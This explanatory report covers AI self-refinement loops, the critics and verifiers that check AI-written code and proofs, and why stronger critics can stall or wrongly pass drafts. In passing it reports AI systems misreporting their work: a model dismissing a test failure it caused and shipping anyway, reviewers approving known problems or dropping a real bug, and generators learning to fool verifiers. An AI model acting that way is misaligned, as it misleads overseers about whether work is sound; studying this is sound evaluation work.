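# When stronger critics stall generator-critic loops in AI self-refinement

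## What a generator-critic loop is and how it can fail to finish

A generator-critic loop is a method for improving an AI model's work through repeated criticism and revision. One model, the generator, produces a draft of an answer, proof, program or paper. A critic, which may be another model or the same model with different instructions, describes in words what is wrong with the draft. The generator then revises the draft to address the objections, and the critic reads the new version. One critique and one revision make a round. The rounds continue until an acceptance rule ends them, usually because the critic has no objections left or the loop has reached its maximum number of rounds.

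If the critic can always find something wrong, the generator always has something to revise, and the loop may never produce a draft that passes. A better critic may therefore keep the loop from finishing, even though it seems obvious that it should improve the result.

### The loop in Self-Refine

The loop got its standard form from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. Their method uses a single large language model (a program that generates text) for every job and changes only the instructions. It needs no extra training. In outline:

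```
draft = generate(task)
history = empty
for t = 0, 1, 2, ...
    feedback = criticise(task, draft)
    if feedback reports no issue, or t has reached the limit:
        return draft
    add draft and feedback to history
    draft = revise(task, history)
```

In the criticism step, the model is told to name a particular passage and propose a concrete change. In the revision step, it receives all the earlier drafts and feedback so that it can avoid repeating its mistakes. The loop stops either after a set number of steps or on a signal in the feedback, such as a score. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four iterations. When the loop reaches its limit, it returns the latest draft even if the latest feedback lists many problems.

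Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the average of a list of numbers, and the first draft is this:

```
def average(xs):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(xs)):
        total += xs[i]
    return total / len(xs)
```

The function is written in Python, which counts positions in a list from 0, so a loop that starts at 1 skips the first number. In round one the critic objects that the average of 2, 4 and 6 comes out as 3.33 instead of 4, because the sum leaves out the 2. The generator changes the starting position to 0. In round two the critic objects that an empty list makes the function divide by zero and crash. The generator adds a line that returns `None`, Python's marker for "no value", when the list is empty. The critic reports no issue with this third version, so the generator-critic loop returns it.

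Madaan and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, including dialogue, code optimisation and mathematical word problems, with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Refined outputs scored about 20 percentage points higher on average than the same model's one-step outputs. That average combines different measures. For some tasks, the score is the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the output, and for others it is the share of problems solved or programs made faster. The models are also long out of date. Still, the result made the loop look like an easy, general way to improve a model's work, and many people adopted it.

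### Where such loops run now

Programming offers the clearest examples. A programmer who wants to change shared code opens a pull request, a proposed change that others review before it joins the product. AI agents now write many pull requests and also review them. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the process used by the team that builds Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Several agents search each pull request for bugs, other agents vote on whether each finding is real, and any finding still open blocks the change. Users outside the company can start a similar process with one command. According to *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), the agent then opens the pull request, reviews it, fixes the problems it judges valid, and keeps working on comments and failed checks for up to seven days.

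AI systems review many AI-written pull requests, though most AI-written code does not get such a review. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) counts 248,641 AI-written pull requests that received at least one AI review, and describes this as a growing minority phenomenon. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that, among agent-written pull requests in popular projects that had any recorded review, about 59% had only agents as reviewers.

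Systems that write mathematical proofs use the same arrangement. Their critic is usually a verifier, which also gives a verdict or score that decides whether the draft passes. The verdict matters a great deal because a proof in ordinary prose can't be run against a set of tests, as a program can.

Developers can also use criticism to train a model. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) distinguish feedback that improves a single answer from feedback that changes the model itself, and show both in one coding agent. The agent writes a fix, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises. Later, its developers collect the successful and failed attempts and train the model on them. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) trains a generator and a critic together, inside a loop that builds web pages. A bad critic does more harm in training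 than in the revision of a single draft, because what the model learns from it affects later answers.

Finally, an AI critic can give its objections to a person. The hope is that people could then supervise work too long or too difficult for them to check unaided. Debate, in which AI models argue against each other in front of a judge, is a related idea.

### Closure, and three ways to miss it

A loop ends well when it reaches closure, meaning that no objection remains that should block acceptance. A loop with a round limit always halts, but it can do so without reaching closure. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) criticizes the usual loop for stopping on the round number without taking account of what the writer has written. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, distinguish loops that exit on a judgement of quality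 from loops that exit when an outside check passes, such as a test suite. They call for a quality threshold or a limit on the number of rounds in loops that rely on judgement, because otherwise the generator may over-edit or swing back and forth. In many coding systems, the harness, which is the software around the agent, determines when to stop. Ronacher (2026), in *The Coming Loop*, describes harnesses that check whether the work is finished each time the agent stops, and send it back if not.

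An earlier version of the early-stopping project claimed one could prove that the rounds must settle down. It treated each round as a contraction, a mathematical operation that brings any two starting points closer together each time it is applied. Repeating a contraction leads to a single resting point, which in a loop would be a draft that further rounds leave unchanged. *Semantic Early-Stopping* withdraws the claim because nobody has shown that text generation by a language model is a contraction, and the same request can produce different text on different occasions. Even if the drafts did settle, the final one could still be bad.

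A loop stalls when the critic keeps raising blocking objections but the draft doesn't get better. For example, a critic reviewing the averaging function might object that returning `None` for an empty list will crash any program that expects a number. The generator changes the function to return 0, and the critic objects that 0 looks like a real average. The generator then makes the function raise an error, the critic objects that the error halts the whole program, and the generator goes back to `None`. Every objection is fair, but the task never specified what to do with an empty list, so no revision can settle the matter.

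Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* describes a run of this sort, in which AI reviewers all saw the same problem but disagreed about how to fix it, and reached no stable version in three rounds. A loop can also stall through repetition. In a loop for improving applications for telescope time, *AstroReview* (2025) reports generators that respond to feedback with superficial, near-duplicate edits and reviewers that repeat essentially the same comments.

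A long loop is not necessarily stalled. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), a trade-press report, mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty review rounds overnight, and each round could have removed a real bug. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) describes code for handling refunds in which round after round of review turned up more bugs. Many were real, and some may have come from the previous round's fixes. The number of objections does not show whether the draft is improving, so it is not enough to distinguish a stall from slow progress.

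False closure is the opposite failure, in which the loop ends by accepting a draft that still has a serious fault. For example, Self-Refine gained at most 0.2 percentage points on mathematical problems, which Madaan and colleagues attribute to the criticism step. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, but only 74.8% of its first answers were right. If both figures describe the same set of problems, at least 19 in every 100 answers were wrong but approved.

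A loop can reach false closure even when the critic finds the fault. In March 2026, an Anthropic engineer writing about agents that build whole applications described an early evaluator that identified legitimate problems, reasoned that they were minor, and approved the work. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes a system in which one agent reviews code and a second agent checks the review. In one case, the reviewer approved the code and the second agent pointed out a real bug. The reviewer rebutted the point without citing any code, the second agent gave way, and the final review omitted the bug.

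The remaining bad outcome is a draft that revision has made worse. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes one such case. A strong model fixed the way a web browser reads colour values, and the fix passed every test. The reviewer correctly pointed out that the fix came without new tests of its own. A weaker model then added the tests, but it also rewrote the rounding arithmetic, which broke a test that had passed before. It dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes and shipped the code. The damage came entirely from the revision, so a critic better at finding faults in the original draft would not have prevented it.

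### What "a stronger critic" can mean

"Stronger critic" can mean three different things, and whether a loop finishes depends a good deal on which one is meant.

A "stronger" critic may mean one that finds more of the real faults, or one that raises fewer false alarms, which are objections to something that is not wrong. Recall measures the first, as the share of real faults that the critic finds. Precision measures the second, as the share of the critic's objections that are correct. If one critic has higher recall and another has higher precision, neither is simply the stronger. For example, the first draft of the averaging function has two bugs: it skips a number, and it crashes on an empty list. A critic that reports only the skipped number has a recall of one half and perfect precision. A critic that reports both bugs, but also wrongly claims that the function fails on negative numbers,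 has perfect recall and a precision of two thirds.

Some tools let the user favor precision or recall. Claude Code's review command has an effort setting, and Osmani explains that low settings show only the highest-confidence findings. Higher settings also show some less certain ones. Raising the setting should increase recall and reduce precision, although a better model might improve both at once.

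A critic can also be stronger by applying a stricter standard. For example, a critic might report both bugs in the averaging function, raise no false alarms, and then refuse to pass the code until `xs` has a more descriptive name. That last objection is correct, so it doesn't lower precision, but it is a trivial objection, meaning one too minor to justify a revision. Even with perfect recall and precision, this critic could keep the loop running for as long as there are names to improve. Anthropic's early evaluator, by contrast, found real problems but applied too lax a standard to act on them.

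Severity labels help separate finding problems from deciding whether a draft is acceptable. Anthropic's documentation for automated code review sorts findings into important ones, "nits" (trivial objections) and bugs that were in the code before the change. With such labels, an acceptance rule outside the critic can determine whether a draft passes, and the same list of findings can block a draft under one rule but not under another.

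### Two opposite uses of "false positive"

In the literature on critics, "false positive" can mean two opposite mistakes, because a "positive" is whatever a test is looking for. If the critic looks for faults, a false positive is an objection to something that is fine. The term has this meaning in the tool agent-reviews' *Break the bot review doom loop*, where the agent replies that it won't make a fix when a review bot's comment turns out to be a false positive. If a verifier looks for correct answers, as is common in work on mathematics, a false positive is a wrong answer that passes.

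| What happens | If "positive" means a fault | If "positive" means a pass | Unambiguous name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound draft fails review | false positive | false negative | wrongful rejection |
| A faulty draft passes review | false negative | false positive | wrongful acceptance |

Wrongful rejection and wrongful acceptance are mistaken verdicts on a whole draft, while a false alarm is a single mistaken objection. A critic can raise a false alarm and still be right to reject the draft, if the draft deserves to fail for some other reason.

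### The open question

A stronger critic may or may not raise objections faster than revision can settle them. A draft may contain only so many serious faults, and a critic with high recall could find them all in the first round or two and then stop objecting. But if each revision introduces new faults, it will find those as well, and a critic with a strict enough standard may never stop objecting.

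If stalls do become more common as critics improve, the cause could be the critic's false alarms or the standard it applies. The cause could also be elsewhere in the loop. The generator could be breaking one thing while it repairs another, or the acceptance rule could be letting any objection, however small, block the draft.

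## When objections are raised faster than they are resolved: a simple model

Whether a loop settles depends on how many faults each round removes and how many it adds. The fault-balance model below uses simple arithmetic to show which properties of the critic and the generator matter. The model is this report's own illustration, and its inputs are made up, not measured.

### The balance of faults

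Suppose a draft has N real faults at the start of a round. The critic finds a fraction d of them (its recall). The generator tries to fix each fault found, and each attempt succeeds with probability s. The critic also raises false alarms, and the generator acts on f of them per round. Every change adds b new faults on average, whether it responds to a real fault or a false alarm.

In one round, the generator therefore makes dN + f changes. It removes sdN faults and adds b(dN + f), so the next round starts with:

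```
N(next) = N - s·d·N + b·(d·N + f)
        = N·(1 - d·(s - b)) + b·f
```

If b is larger than s, the average attempt to fix a fault adds more than it removes, and the draft gets worse every round. If b equals s, the draft still gains bf faults per round because of the false alarms. The number of faults settles only if s is larger than b. It then approaches the value of N that the equation leaves unchanged:

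```
N* = b·f / (d·(s - b))
```

At that point the critic raises dN* real objections and f false alarms per round, and the two add up to:

```
objections per round = f·s / (s - b)
```

Recall cancels out of this last formula. A critic with higher recall finds a larger share of the faults, but there are proportionally fewer faults to find, so the number it finds is the same.

With s = 0.8, b = 0.2, f = 1 false alarm per round and recall d = 0.5, the draft settles at 0.67 faults and receives 1.33 objections per round. Raising recall alone to 0.9 lowers the faults to 0.37 and leaves the objections at 1.33. But if false alarms also double, the draft settles at 0.74 faults, slightly more than with the original critic, and objections double to 2.67 per round. Higher recall reduces the final number of faults only if false alarms grow by a smaller factor than recall, which here grows by a factor of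 1.8.

The path to that final state matters too. The table follows a draft that starts with ten faults.

| | d = 0.5, f = 1 | d = 0.9, f = 1 | d = 0.9, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections in the first round | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Faults left after one round | 7.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Faults left after four rounds | 2.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Faults in the long run | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Objections per round in the long run | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

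After four rounds, the most that Self-Refine allowed, even the critic with twice the false alarms has left far fewer faults than the critic with low recall. The low-recall critic doesn't overtake it until round 14. So in a short loop, high recall justifies many false alarms.

A loop without a round limit can stop only after a round in which the critic raises no blocking objection. Suppose every objection blocks, and objections arise independently and at random, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of 1.33 objections per round, about 26% of rounds have none. With an average of 2.67, only 7% do, so the loop waits nearly four times as long for a chance to stop. Recall affects how reliably a round without objections indicates that no faults remain. On the same assumption, a fault remains after 28% of such rounds when recall is 0.5, but after only 4% when recall is 0.9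 and f is 1. In this model, false alarms cause the stalls, and low recall causes most of the false closures.

The critic's precision, the share of its objections that identify real faults, also falls during the run. For all three critics in the table, it is above 80% in the first round and falls in the long run to b/s, which is one quarter. Mostly wrong objections late in a loop therefore don't show that the critic was poor from the start, because it may have run out of real faults to find.

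If the generator ignores every false alarm, f is zero and the faults eventually disappear. Trivial objections should also count toward f, because acting on them removes no serious faults and may add some.

The closest published model concerns the correction of large datasets. Yrjänäinen, Jonasson and Magnusson (2025), in *Iterative Data Curation with Theoretical Guarantees*, assume that each edit either removes an error or adds one. If a revision addresses a share λ of the errors and a share r of its edits are wrong, the expected number of errors is multiplied by 1 − λ(1 − 2r). This is the fault-balance equation with d = λ, s = 1 − r, b = r and no false alarms. Their procedure checks a random sample of the edits and accepts the revision only if enough of them are correct. They prove that the number of errors then falls to zero with probability one, provided that the sample size and threshold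 keep the expected share of wrong edits in accepted revisions below half.

That proof requires that someone can tell whether a single edit is correct, and that the number of edits shrinks along with the number of errors. Neither condition carries over easily to a generator-critic loop, and a critic that still objects to a perfect draft breaks the second. The check on each edit is still worth borrowing, because it keeps b down by rejecting bad revisions.

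*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an equation of the same general form for multi-step reasoning. It notes that published results on self-correction, tool use and multi-agent systems do not establish that errors shrink from step to step. The early-stopping project withdrew its claim because of the same gap in the evidence. Whether s exceeds b likewise needs to be measured for each particular loop.

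### One sound draft, many checks

Some acceptance rules require a draft to pass several checks in a row. If each check wrongly rejects a sound draft with probability w, and the checks are independent, the draft passes all n of them with probability (1 − w)^n. DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof-writing system from the AI company DeepSeek, has a rule with 64 checks. For n = 64 the formula gives:

| Wrongful-rejection rate per check | Chance that a sound draft passes all 64 |
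|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% |
| 1% | 53% |
| 5% | 4% |

A verifier that is right about sound drafts 99 times in 100 would still fail almost half of them under this rule. A failed draft then goes back for a revision it did not need, which may introduce a fault.

The rule is appealing because it catches faulty drafts. If a faulty proof has a 90% chance of passing any one check, it has about a 0.1% chance of passing 64 independent ones. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a similar rule, accepting a proof only if every run of the verifier accepts it. Extra runs can only add reported errors, so they catch more faulty proofs but also reject more sound ones. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) describes a method that checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on, rejecting the proof as soon as a check reports an error.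 Six levels take up to 63 checks, so small error rates add up here too.

The independence assumption is doubtful because checks by the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose 5% of sound drafts contain an unusual step that the verifier always mistakes for an error, and it never objects to the rest. The wrongful-rejection rate is still 5% per check, but 95% of sound drafts pass all 64 checks, compared with 4% under independence. The other 5% can never pass, no matter how often the loop reruns the verifier. Similarly, if the verifier overlooks a certain fault every time, 64 checks are no more likely to catch it than one.

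*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often AI judges make the same errors. Nine models from seven model families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. If the judges had erred independently at their individual error rates, all nine would have been right on about 29 pairs and all nine wrong on fewer than one. Instead, all nine were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51.

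Kohli converts the average correlation φ between two judges' errors into an effective number of independent judges:

```
n_eff = k / (1 + (k - 1)·φ)
```

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. The figure measures how much information a panel's votes contain, so substituting it for n in (1 − w)^n would be a mistake. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Both experiments compared different models, and repeated checks by a single model could well be more alike.

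### Right answers that turn wrong

For a question with one correct answer, it makes more sense to follow whether the answer is right than to count faults. Suppose each round turns a wrong answer right with probability p and a right answer wrong with probability q. If a share a of the answers are right now, the share after the next round is a(1 − q) + (1 − a)p. Accuracy stops changing when as many answers turn right as turn wrong, which happens at:

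```
long-run accuracy = p / (p + q)
```

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, accuracy tends to 75%. A harsher critic might raise p to 0.4 and q to 0.2. This critic corrects more wrong answers per round, but accuracy now tends to 67% because p is only twice q instead of three times q.

A short trial could easily miss the gentler critic's long-run advantage. If 40% of the answers are right at the start, one round raises accuracy to 56% with the harsher critic and 54% with the gentler one. Both reach 62% after two rounds, and the gentler critic is ahead from then on.

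Researchers have published this model several times under different names. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) split the ability to self-correct into "confidence", the probability of keeping a right answer (1 − q), and "critique", the probability of correcting a wrong one (p). They had Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small, older open model, revise its own answers under different prompts. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, asking the question again gave p = 0.45 and q = 0.08, while a prompt that pushed the model to look for errors gave p = 0.48 and q = 0.22. If those rates persisted, long-run accuracy would be 84% with the first prompt and 68% with the second. On BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions, the critical prompt more than doubled p, but the implied long-run accuracy was still lower, at 58% compared with 68%.

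The next paper from the group, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extends the split to many rounds. Writing L for the long-run accuracy p/(p + q), accuracy after t rounds is:

```
accuracy(t) = L - (1 - p - q)^t · (L - accuracy(0))
```

The starting accuracy affects how accuracy changes from round to round, but not the level it eventually reaches. To test the formula, Yang and colleagues estimated p and q from a single revision and predicted accuracy over five rounds for eight models and eight datasets. The predictions closely matched the measured curves. They also set the starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, and Llama3-8B-Instruct ended up at about the same level each time. However, their revision prompt only repeated the question. The experiments therefore support the formula for a model that reconsiders its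 answer, but it may not hold as well when a critic writes specific objections.

If a generator's accuracy starts above p/(p + q), further rounds lower it. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, and Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, independently express this as a break-even rule in which another round helps only if p/q is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the share of answers already right. That threshold is 3 when a is 75% and 19 when a is 95%. At 95%, as Reitich points out, even correcting every wrong answer could not make up for a q above 1/19, or about 5%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) derives the same relation and notes that it matters most for reasoning models, which already get most questions right. The same critic could therefore help last year's generator but harm this year's more accurate one.

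Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. As long as p is even slightly larger than q, most answers will eventually be right, so a long enough loop can succeed with weak criticism. They ran many loops of up to 80 rounds on each of nine competition problems that a small model had failed to solve by majority vote over 128 attempts. Taking a vote over the final answers solved five of them.

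The critic's verdict had no effect on when those loops stopped. Liu and colleagues also tried a version that accepted a solution after five passes in a row and gave up after ten failures in a row. It solved only two of the nine. Some runs gave up too early, and others accepted a wrong answer.

The formula p/(p + q) does not apply to a loop that stops on a verdict, because the verifier also determines which drafts leave the loop. Liu and colleagues analyse a loop that ends only after five passes in a row. Suppose such a loop starts with a wrong draft, and revision corrects a rejected wrong draft 10% of the time and keeps a rejected right draft right 90% of the time. If the verifier passes wrong drafts 90% of the time and right drafts 95% of the time on each check, their equations give a 6% chance of ending with a right answer. With a stricter verifier that passes wrong drafts 60% of the time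 and right drafts 90% of the time, the chance rises to 53%.

The drawback is that a right draft passes all five checks 59% of the time, down from 77%, and the loop needs more rounds. These inputs are again invented, but they show that harsher criticism can be worthwhile when the extra rejections fall mainly on wrong drafts and the loop can stop once it has a right one.

### The weakest assumptions

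The most doubtful assumption in the fault-balance model is that a critic's recall can rise while everything else stays the same. The extra faults a better critic finds are probably subtler, and the generator may be worse at fixing them. Suppose recall rises from 0.5 to 0.9 but s falls from 0.8 to 0.4, with b and f unchanged. The draft then settles at 1.11 faults instead of 0.67, and objections rise from 1.33 to 2 per round. With these values of recall, b and f, the draft ends up with more faults than it had under the weaker critic whenever s falls below 0.53.

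Some evidence suggests that s depends on the kind of fault. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% for a stronger model from DeepSeek, whose errors were more often in the setup or the logic. Over three rounds of reflection, GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors, while the DeepSeek model reached 20% in the first round and then stopped improving. If generators and critics both improve, the remaining faults may be mostly the kind that are harder to correct.

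Like the success rate, the damage per change varies. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the same model also received material written by a second model, it broke 100. That material was not a critique, so the result doesn't show that long critiques do similar harm, but b and q depend on the generator's input.

The rates are also unlikely to stay constant over many rounds, because the easy corrections come first. Suppose half the wrong answers have a 60% chance of correction per round and the other half have none. The average p is 30% in the first round, 17% in the second and 8% in the third, even though no individual answer has become harder to correct. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that repeated revision added almost no new information after the first pass, in runs of up to five. Yang and colleagues, however,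 found nearly constant rates for Llama3-8B-Instruct. *MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same two states, which it calls a deliberate simplification and defends by arguing that the measured rates are stable enough for prediction. That may be true of some models and tasks, but a forecast for twenty rounds based on one measured revision deserves little trust.

All these models also assume that the critic reads the current draft. In a multi-agent system, an objection may arrive after the draft has changed. Itkin (2026) models such delays in *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* and finds thresholds beyond which the agents' beliefs become unstable. The effect disappears when the agents answer factual questions with grounded checks.

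Finally, using a single figure for recall implies that the critic has some chance of finding every fault. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), a study of systems that pass an answer to a stronger model only if a verifier rejects it, divides errors into those the verifier can detect and those it cannot. Its correction loop works directly only on the detectable errors, so the others decrease only if some of the improvement carries over to them.

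If the critic in the fault-balance model can never see one in ten of the new faults that revision introduces, those invisible faults accumulate. With s = 0.8, b = 0.2 and f = 1, they build up at about one every forty rounds, and twice as fast if false alarms double. This hardly matters in a loop of four rounds, but it does in a loop of fifty or more, and the number of objections per round would not reflect it.

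## Missed faults, false alarms and trivial objections in AI critics

In the fault-balance model, a critic with higher recall leaves fewer faults in the long run only if its false alarms grow by a smaller factor than its recall. Most of the evidence on whether real critics meet that condition comes from code review, where people can often confirm that a bug is real.

### Why finding more faults brings more false alarms

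A critic that reads a program will come across some passages that are almost certainly wrong and others that only might be. Suppose there are ten such passages. Four have a 90% chance of being real faults, three have a 50% chance and three have a 10% chance. If there are no faults elsewhere, the critic can expect these results:

| Passages reported | Real faults | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
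|---|---|---|---|---|
| The likeliest 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 90% | 67% |
| The likeliest 7 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 73% | 94% |
| All 10 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 54% | 100% |

Reporting seven passages instead of four multiplies recall by 1.4 and false alarms by almost five. The critic has lowered its threshold for flagging a passage without getting better at telling good code from bad, and the passages it adds are the most likely of the seven to be fine.

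A more capable critic would examine the three doubtful passages more closely and identify which were wrong. It could then raise recall without adding false alarms. So a rise in recall can come from a lower threshold or from better judgement, but only a lower threshold makes stalls more likely.

### CriticGPT and the length of a critique

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied this trade-off with CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained at OpenAI to criticize code. A rater who doesn't know where a bug is will struggle to tell which critique is better, so they paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers. The programmers described each bug as if they had caught it in review, and checked that an existing AI critic missed it at least once in three attempts.

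The same programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases.

Longer critiques caught more bugs, but they also contained more invented bugs and trivial objections. To control the balance, McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT write 28 critiques of each answer, repeatedly forcing it to quote another passage and comment on it. They kept the critique with the highest total:

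```
total = reward model's score + length bonus × number of objections
```

Suppose a critique with two objections scores 1.0 and one with five objections scores 0.4. A bonus of 0.1 per objection keeps the short critique ahead, 1.2 to 0.9, but a bonus of 0.3 puts the long one ahead, 1.9 to 1.6. McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the bonus and found that critiques that covered more of the serious problems also contained more spurious claims. They could not say which balance was best for training a model, since that would have required a separate training run for each.

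Adding a human reviewer gave a better result than any point on the curve. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted comments and seldom added any. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of unaided reviewers, and had fewer false alarms and trivial objections than CriticGPT's own. A second reader who only deletes objections can therefore improve critiques beyond what adjusting the length bonus can achieve.

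CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. Whenever it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

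The comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers to which CriticGPT had objected. About three quarters of the objections did not lead to a substantially lower rating, so if any objection could block acceptance, most of the answers sent back for revision would have been good.

### When an objection is worth raising

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that OpenAI built for everyday use. By October 2025 it handled more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. They chose precision over recall because programmers stop using a noisy reviewer, and they wanted findings that maximize this quantity:

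```
P(correct) × cost saved
  - cost of human checking
  - P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

An objection is worth raising when its chance of being correct is above (V + F)/(S + F), where S is the time saved if it is correct, V is the time spent checking it, and F is the additional time lost if it is a false alarm. Suppose checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. For a bug that would waste an hour, the reviewer should speak up if it is more than 21% sure. For a bug that would waste 20 hours, 1.2% is enough. For a poor variable name that would waste 4 minutes, the threshold is above 100%, so the reviewer should say nothing even when it is certain. Trębacz and colleagues likewise note that a correct comment about style can have negative value.

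The same reasoning applies to a loop in which no person checks the objections. In the fault-balance model, acting on an objection that is correct with probability P removes sP faults on average and adds b. This helps only if P is above b/s, which is 25% with the earlier numbers. The critic's precision also falls to this threshold in the long run, so the loop continues until the average objection does no good. A generator that ignored the objections less likely to be correct would end with a better draft.

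The developers can adjust this trade-off by instructing the reviewer to report only the most critical and certain problems, as many problems as possible, or something in between. But GPT-5 both caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository (all the project's files) and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. For example, a critic that sees only a change to the averaging function can't tell whether another file already rules out empty lists, but it can find out by reading that file.

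The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. These percentages don't measure precision, because an author can dismiss a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. The 64% of pull requests that received no comments may matter more for whether a loop ends. A loop that runs until the critic stops objecting can finish if the critic often raises no objections, although a lack of objections doesn't prove that the code is sound.

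### Why training calls for a different critic

Trębacz and colleagues argue that the checker used to train a generator and the reviewer that people see should be tuned in opposite ways. During training, automated checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise some false alarms, and they can draw on extra information about the task. A reviewer in use has to infer what the programmer intended, often from an incomplete specification, and each false alarm makes people trust it a little less. If one checker did both jobs, the generator might learn to write overcautious or stylized code to pass its checks.

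*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of mistaken verdicts in training, partly supports this. Random wrongful rejections mostly slow learning. Wrongful acceptances are more dangerous if the generator can learn to trigger them, because it then produces more and more of whatever fools the verifier, and training can collapse. Wrongful rejections are also harmful when they follow a pattern. In one experiment, the verifier rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

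A generator-critic loop revising a draft has more in common with human-facing review than with training. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, so a few false alarms make little difference, whereas in a loop a false alarm leads directly to a change in the only draft.

### Do stronger critics escape the trade-off?

A more capable critic should catch more bugs with the same number of findings. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) provide data to check this in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each of which introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Critics reviewed the changes without knowing there was a bug and ranked their findings by severity. Three AI judges then decided whether any finding matched the known bug. The table gives averages over bugs that people caught before the change was merged and bugs they caught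 later.

| Critic | Findings per review | Known bug ranked first | Known bug in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9 | 25% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 39% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 42% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked for more findings | 10.0 | 43% | 71% |

Opus 4.8 caught the known bug far more often than Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, while writing about as many findings, which is a real improvement in judgement. The gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 is harder to interpret because reviews also became nearly three times as long. In five months, the share of bugs caught in the top five findings rose from 48% to 72%, but the share caught by the first finding alone rose by only six percentage points.

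Some of the extra findings may well be real bugs that nobody recorded, since each change has only one known bug. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, recall within the top ten findings rose by a factor of 1.6, while findings other than the known bug rose by a factor of three, from about 1.8 to 5.5 per review. In the fault-balance model, Opus 5 would leave fewer faults than Opus 4.6 in the long run only if the share of these other findings that are false or trivial is at most about half what it was for Opus 4.6. In a loop of a few rounds, Opus 5 would probably leave fewer faults even without that reduction, because its recall is higher.

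Asking for more findings helped some models much more than others. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol added about 22 findings for each additional known bug in its top ten, while Opus 5 added about 270. Opus 5 was already reporting nearly everything it could recognize, so the request mostly lengthened its list. The critics ranked their findings well, with 89% of the known bugs they found appearing among their first three findings. A loop could therefore discard the end of each list and lose few of these bugs.

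A better harness can also raise both recall and precision. In *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), agents operate apps through their screens and look for planted defects. Claude Opus filed 237 reports in Claude Code and 383 in a simpler harness, but its recall and precision were both higher in Claude Code.

Missed faults and false alarms can rise together partly because they are often the same comment, one that misdiagnoses a real fault. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, had eight AI models review 265 changes that had introduced security flaws into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. In 68% of misses, the critic reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw, but explained it wrongly. For example, one change to the file-transfer program curl made it use memory it had already released. Four critics said that the program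 never released the memory. A generator that believed them would add code to release it, which would not fix the flaw.

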